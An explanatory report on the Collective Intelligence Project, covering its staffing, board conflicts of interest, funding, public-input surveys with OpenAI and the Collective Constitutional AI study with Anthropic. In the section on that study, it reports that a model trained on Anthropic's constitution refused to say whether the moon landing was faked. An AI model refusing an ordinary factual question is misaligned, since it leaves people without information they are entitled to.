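CIP had very few staff in its first year. Its list of hires for 2024 includes a research director (Zarinah Agnew), staff for operations and communications (Joal Stein) and special projects (Evan Hadfield), and a "founding engineer" (James Padolsey). That last title suggests CIP had not employed an engineer before. In 2023 the founders must have done most of this work themselves or with help from partner organisations.

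At least one of them had other commitments. Siddarth was a master's student at the Oxford Internet Institute from September 2022 to September 2024, probably part-time, because the degree usually takes a year. She began a doctorate there the following month. Her Oxford profile lists both the doctorate and the Microsoft job as current, but it is probably out of date, since she said she had left Microsoft when CIP started.

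The British government took up more of the founders' time. In 2023 it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study the risks of the most capable models, and later that year it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists CIP among nine partner organisations, most of which worked on technical testing, security or catastrophic risk. According to its annual report, CIP instead helped to found and staff two of the institute's teams, one on the effects of AI on society and one on AI and democracy, and Siddarth led the second. By the end of 2024 CIP was "closing out" this work.

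The arrangement gave a two-year-old organisation influence inside a government body that had access to the leading laboratories' models. CIP could hardly have bought that influence with $375,000. For part of 2024, its executive director was therefore running a government team while also studying at Oxford. In its annual report, CIP did not give the terms of the arrangement or say who paid the founders for their time.

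Audrey Tang became CIP's fifth hire of 2024 when she joined as a senior research fellow in May, the month she left office as Taiwan's first digital minister. Her ministry had held an alignment assembly in March, so she had already used CIP's method in government.

CIP also has an advisory council and a community council. It describes the community council as "an evolving group of allies and fellow travelers" who hold quarterly calls, share their work and support one another's projects. CIP does not say that this council has any power over its budget or leadership. The white paper had suggested that an organisation might elect its board or give one director's seat to a collective process, but CIP mentions neither when describing its own board.

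By October 2026 the team had grown to about nine people in working roles, including a head of global partnerships, a lead product manager who had come from Meta and a lead product engineer. Some were not full-time; Padolsey, for instance, was also working on a start-up AI safety laboratory. A group of research fellows and associates, several of them doctoral students at Berkeley, worked alongside the staff. The Collective Intelligence Project's October team page gives both Siddarth and Stein the title of executive director, while an archived version from September still had Stein in charge of communications and operations. They may share the job, or Stein may be taking over. At the end of 2025, the organisation had predicted in *Democracy and AI* (2025) that 2026 would be "a year of transition", without mentioning a change of leadership.

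### Independence from AI companies

Huang went to work for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2024, apparently in September. CIP and Anthropic had already jointly studied public input into a model's principles. She kept a role at CIP, and on paper it grew. In September 2025 CIP listed her as co-founder and technology advisor. A year later she was a board director and the board's secretary. The team page identifies only one other director, the interim president, whose "day job is working on language models at Google".

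If those two are the whole board, everyone with formal authority over CIP's executive directors works for a company whose products CIP wants the public to help steer. A nonprofit's board approves the budget, hires and dismisses the director, and decides how to handle conflicts of interest, so those two board members would have to rule on their own conflicts.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says that all its money comes from charitable gifts and that it "currently does not accept funding" from business partners or paid contracts. The word "currently" leaves room to change this policy, but for now it is a real restriction. An organisation with CIP's skills could sell consulting or testing to AI companies, and would then have to keep those customers happy.

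However, the policy does not keep out all corporate money. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, appears among CIP's funders for 2024 and 2025, and its gifts count as philanthropy even though Google builds some of the most capable models. The policy also does not limit unpaid cooperation. CIP named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral AI as partners in 2025, and described joint work with Anthropic and the Indian organisation Karya to test how well models answer legal and farming questions in India. CIP may have to publish evaluation results that embarrass a director's employer.

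There is a reasonable case for having directors from Anthropic and Google. CIP's method works only if the laboratories act on what the public tells them, and people inside the laboratories know which decisions are still open and whom to persuade. The two companies are also rivals, so a director from one would have little reason to let CIP flatter the other. But their rivalry would not stop CIP from favouring both companies on questions where their interests coincide, such as whether the public should be able to block a release.

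None of this is evidence that either director has influenced CIP's findings. Requiring directors to withdraw from decisions about their employers would deal with part of the problem, and appointing independent directors would deal with more of it. Disclosing their employers would be easier still. The team page mentions the interim president's job at Google, but Huang's biography on that page covers DeepMind and her earlier research, not Anthropic.

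## What became of the launch plans, 2023 to 2026

Of the eight main plans that CIP announced in February 2023, the assembly on language models went furthest and soon became the programme's main focus. CIP also held a workshop that was probably the one it had promised, and it published research related to two more plans, the CI Corporation and the work with Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. CIP's list of its 2023 assemblies and its review of 2024 give no outcome for the other four: the tests on the SpeakEasy discussion platform, the liquid-democracy recommender, the Almanac and the microgrants.

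### Plans that stalled or shrank

In the white paper, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote that it was already testing liquid democracy in recommender systems and adding language-model features to SpeakEasy. Neither project appears in the organisation's 2024 year in review. The Almanac was supposed to map existing work. The closest thing to it in the review is a "Roadmap for Democratic AI", which lists steps that other organisations could take.

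Lack of money may explain the missing microgrants, since the founders had said they would need more than their first $200,000 to pay for them. OpenAI later funded similar experiments. Huang told Scott that CIP had helped shape the company's 2023 call for proposals to give the public a say in AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received $100,000 each, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

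The founders had planned the workshop with the Cooperative AI Foundation for May 2023. Huang told Scott that CIP had hosted a workshop in Oxford in April on the promised subject, how AI might improve institutions. She didn't mention the foundation, but it was probably the same event.

Within months, the CI Corporation went from a "first pilot" to a distant ambition. In the same interview, Huang called it a "long-term goal" and much of the thinking behind it "very blue sky", because it depended on slow legal and financial innovation. The founders' 18-month deadline for putting new company structures into practice passed in August 2024, and CIP's review of that year names no company that had adopted one. For technology institutions, the review lists papers, although CIP had favored "pilots over papers". "Shared Code", written with Nathan Schneider, explored how AI laboratories could make their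 own governance more democratic. "Predistribution over Redistribution" argued for building a fairer economy in advance rather than sharing out AI's profits after companies had made them. The CI Corporation's main feature, a cap on investors' returns, also shares out profits after the fact, so CIP's own argument had moved away from it.

### The digital commons paper

The white paper had promised research with Jacobs's office on governing generative models as a commons problem. A month after the launch, *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) addressed that subject. The title page lists CIP as their only affiliation, and it is unclear whether the partnership with Jacobs's office contributed to the paper.

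Huang and Siddarth built on their earlier argument that language models draw on the digital commons and can flood it with poor text. Later models may then train on that text. They compared this to radiocarbon dating, where nuclear tests and fossil fuels have made newer samples unreliable under standard methods. Internet text written after a certain date might likewise become unusable for ordinary training. People may also contribute less, because a chatbot's answer replaces a visit to Wikipedia or because artists don't want to supply training data. If artists retreat to platforms that block scraping, the companies that own those platforms gain power.

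Huang and Siddarth defined a commons as a resource that people can exhaust by using it, like a fishery, but a web page does not run out when a company copies it. Their argument about pollution and lost contributions is stronger, though limits on copying would do little about pollution. They also saw problems with the usual remedies. Stricter copyright, for example, could lead large rights holders to rewrite their standard contracts to acquire the training rights to everything they license, leaving individual writers no better off.

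They made three proposals:

- a consortium to monitor models' effects, audit companies and develop shared tools, with enough outside members to stop AI companies from writing the standards to suit themselves
- norms or rules under which companies contribute high-quality datasets, including data on how people use their models
- ownership or governance rights for people who supply valuable training data, such as a group of artists who jointly train and run an image model

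The third proposal comes closest to the CI Corporation because it would give people outside the company some formal power over it. Huang and Siddarth left its details to further research and acknowledged that few of the harms they described had been studied. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025), which grew out of a European Commission workshop, cites their paper.

### From citizens' assembly to alignment assembly

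The founders had planned to run a citizens' assembly on decisions about releasing language models. Members of these assemblies usually hear from experts and deliberate over days or months. Huang told Scott that assemblies were useful but too slow and expensive for the many smaller decisions that companies like OpenAI make. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later put the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1 million to $2 million and of a global assembly at more than $10 million. The grants that can be dated to 2023 and tied to CIP came to $375,000, so it could not have afforded either.

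CIP designed the "alignment assembly" as a cheaper procedure that other organisations could copy. As Huang described it, the organisers first choose a decision they want to influence and ask whether public input would improve it, as it might when a few researchers cannot know how millions of people use a product. They then pick an audience, a question and a tool. They combine the answers, hold a roundtable where some participants meet engineers and researchers, and publish the results. They also have to persuade whoever makes the decision to commit to using the input.

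Organisers need to word the question carefully because the decision may be too technical to put to the public directly. For example, Siddarth said at an OpenAI event that Andresen wrote up that organisers can't ask people what kinds of evaluations they would design for models, but can ask what worries them and leave experts to work out how to test for it.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* page lists five processes for 2023. The first asked participants in the White House's Summit for Democracy how generative AI would affect democracy. CIP then worked with OpenAI, Taiwan's digital ministry, Anthropic and Creative Commons. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, wanted to know how to respond when AI companies train on work under those licences. "Assembly" is a loose description of the processes with OpenAI and Anthropic, because nearly all the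 participants in both voted on short statements online and never spoke to one another.

### The survey with OpenAI

Over two weeks in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,000 Americans to learn which AI risks the public thought developers should measure. Participants ranked and wrote endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe". The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, according to CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023).

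Participants used All Our Ideas, a tool that shows two statements at a time, to choose which one mattered more. They could also add their own statements. After moderation the pool held 136 statements, 92 from CIP and 44 from participants. The tool scores each statement by how often it wins, and participants had written all of the top five. The leading statement, about people relying on AI they don't understand, scored 67, which means it would beat another statement chosen at random about two times in three.

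CIP's main findings were that people wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any single risk, feared overreliance on AI, and worried about misuse such as disinformation and hate speech. CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance ranked highest, and worry about overbearing rules ranked last. The lowest-ranked statement called for scrapping regulations and letting AI "run wild".

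The finding on regulation is weaker than it looks. Participants were completing a sentence that began by presenting the subject as making AI safe, so a statement against rules was an awkward ending. The two top categories also contained only five statements each. The result on overreliance is more convincing, because a participant raised it unprompted and people at the roundtable described it in their own lives. One daily user of ChatGPT compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

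OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining the roundtable, considering the report and responding to it. Six members of the public took part. CIP then made six recommendations, including that companies develop tests for overreliance, monitor models after release and show that they enforce their own usage policies. OpenAI kept its promise, and in its written response it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work already under way. It did not commit to a particular test, a deadline or a change to its release rules. CIP had said the results would inform OpenAI's "model evaluations and release criteria", but the response gives no example of the results informing either.

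### The study with Anthropic

Anthropic was a more promising partner because it already trained its models using a written list of principles, called a constitution. In Constitutional AI, as the method is called, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then rewards responses like the ones it picked. Changing the list therefore changes what the training rewards. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if the public wrote the list.

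They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants used a modified version of Polis and had to vote 30 times before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not bring about, 275 statements remained.

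To choose among them, the team multiplied the levels of support in the different opinion groups that Polis had found:

consensus(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Multiplying the two groups' levels of support lowers the score of a statement that either group dislikes. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other scores 0.57, while one with 85 percent in both scores about 0.72. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

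About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
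|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The two models were about equally capable. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test called BBQ. Some BBQ questions don't give enough context to answer them, so a confident answer may rest on a stereotype. Bias fell more for disability than for most other dimensions, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the team trained only one model per constitution, so they could not measure how much the bias scores vary by chance between training runs.

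It is unclear which model did better on harm, because Huang and colleagues called the score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table. Human raters' scores for the two models differed by 22 points, a barely significant gap that amounts to one model winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The public model's answers matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the whole spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. But it was more willing to answer questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

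The team had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, CIP wrote "We'd call this a success!" but said it was more excited about the process than about the model. That emphasis seems right, since the study showed that a company can turn public input into training instructions without making a model less capable.

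Anthropic put one result of the public input into its products. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which it published in March 2024, reports that the company added a principle that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic had already published most of the other principles in May 2023, before the public had any input.

### Consultation without power

The main objection to alignment assemblies is that the company helps to set the question and can ignore the answer. The two early cases give this objection some support. In the OpenAI survey, moderators removed a statement that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", on the grounds that nobody could act on it. A company could act on it by not releasing a model, but the survey was about how to make AI safe and did not accommodate people who didn't want AI. In the Anthropic study, participants could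 shape a chatbot's behavior and priorities but had no say over whether the company should build it, when to release it or who should profit.

Huang and colleagues themselves warned that their work could do harm by distracting from public input into companies' organisation and governance, or by seeming suitable for decisions it was not designed for.

Anthropic also decided how much of the result to use. It adopted one principle from a constitution with 95 ideas, and that principle was unlikely to upset customers or cost much. The study gave the public no say in later versions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic presented the new constitution it published in January 2026 as its own current thinking, which would change over time.

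CIP's reply is to get a company to commit to a written response before asking the public anything, so that the company cannot quietly drop the results. In its report on the OpenAI survey, CIP went further and recommended that outside organisations run such processes under written agreements, or under independent rules like the charter of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The Claude 3 principle is the best evidence that consultation can change a product that people use. But OpenAI committed only to consider and respond, and it could do both without changing anything. TIME described "a big gap" between such consultations and an industry that reflects what people want. CIP seems to agree, since it concedes in its Mozilla Data Collective profile that "usable leverage remains limited".

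In 2023, CIP and Taiwan's digital ministry asked the public how the government should respond to generative AI, and in March 2024 the ministry held a nationwide assembly on the integrity of online information. A government has a stronger reason to listen to the public than a company does, because it has to face voters. CIP credits its method with shaping Taiwan's AI policy, but its 2024 review does not name a specific policy that changed as a result.

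### CIP's work in 2025 and 2026

After the Anthropic study, CIP started a platform called Community Models, where a group can write principles for its own model. Its early partners included a network of grandmothers who wanted to preserve elders' knowledge, and a project to build a chatbot for people leaving prison. This partly avoids the problem of power, because a community doesn't have to persuade a laboratory to adopt its principles, though the community still depends on whoever supplies the underlying model.

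The larger project is Global Dialogues, a recurring survey that began with a pilot in 2024. The Collective Intelligence Project asked participants 40 questions in eight languages and estimated that the pilot cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as traditional methods. More than 75 percent said they would give up significant benefits, including medical advances, to stop any single actor from dominating AI. Because the choice was hypothetical, the figure is better evidence of widespread worry than of how much people would sacrifice.

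In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project combined Global Dialogues with Weval, a platform that turns what the public wants into tests for AI models. Laboratories and governments are meant to use those tests to steer the models. The OpenAI survey had also aimed to let public concerns determine what developers measure. A published test gives CIP a little more leverage than a report, because outsiders can run it and compare companies without their cooperation. CIP reviews its work at the end of the year, so it has not yet published its account of 2026.

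CIP has kept its 2023 mission sentence word for word, but it now describes its work more narrowly. In 2023 it planned to improve how groups make decisions about transformative technology in general, and to create new kinds of institutions to carry out those decisions. It now says on its site that it runs "scalable experiments to accelerate positive AI development through collective input". This description still includes public input but no longer mentions bioengineering, blockchain finance or new kinds of company. CIP now relies mainly on existing laboratories and governments to act on what the public tells it.
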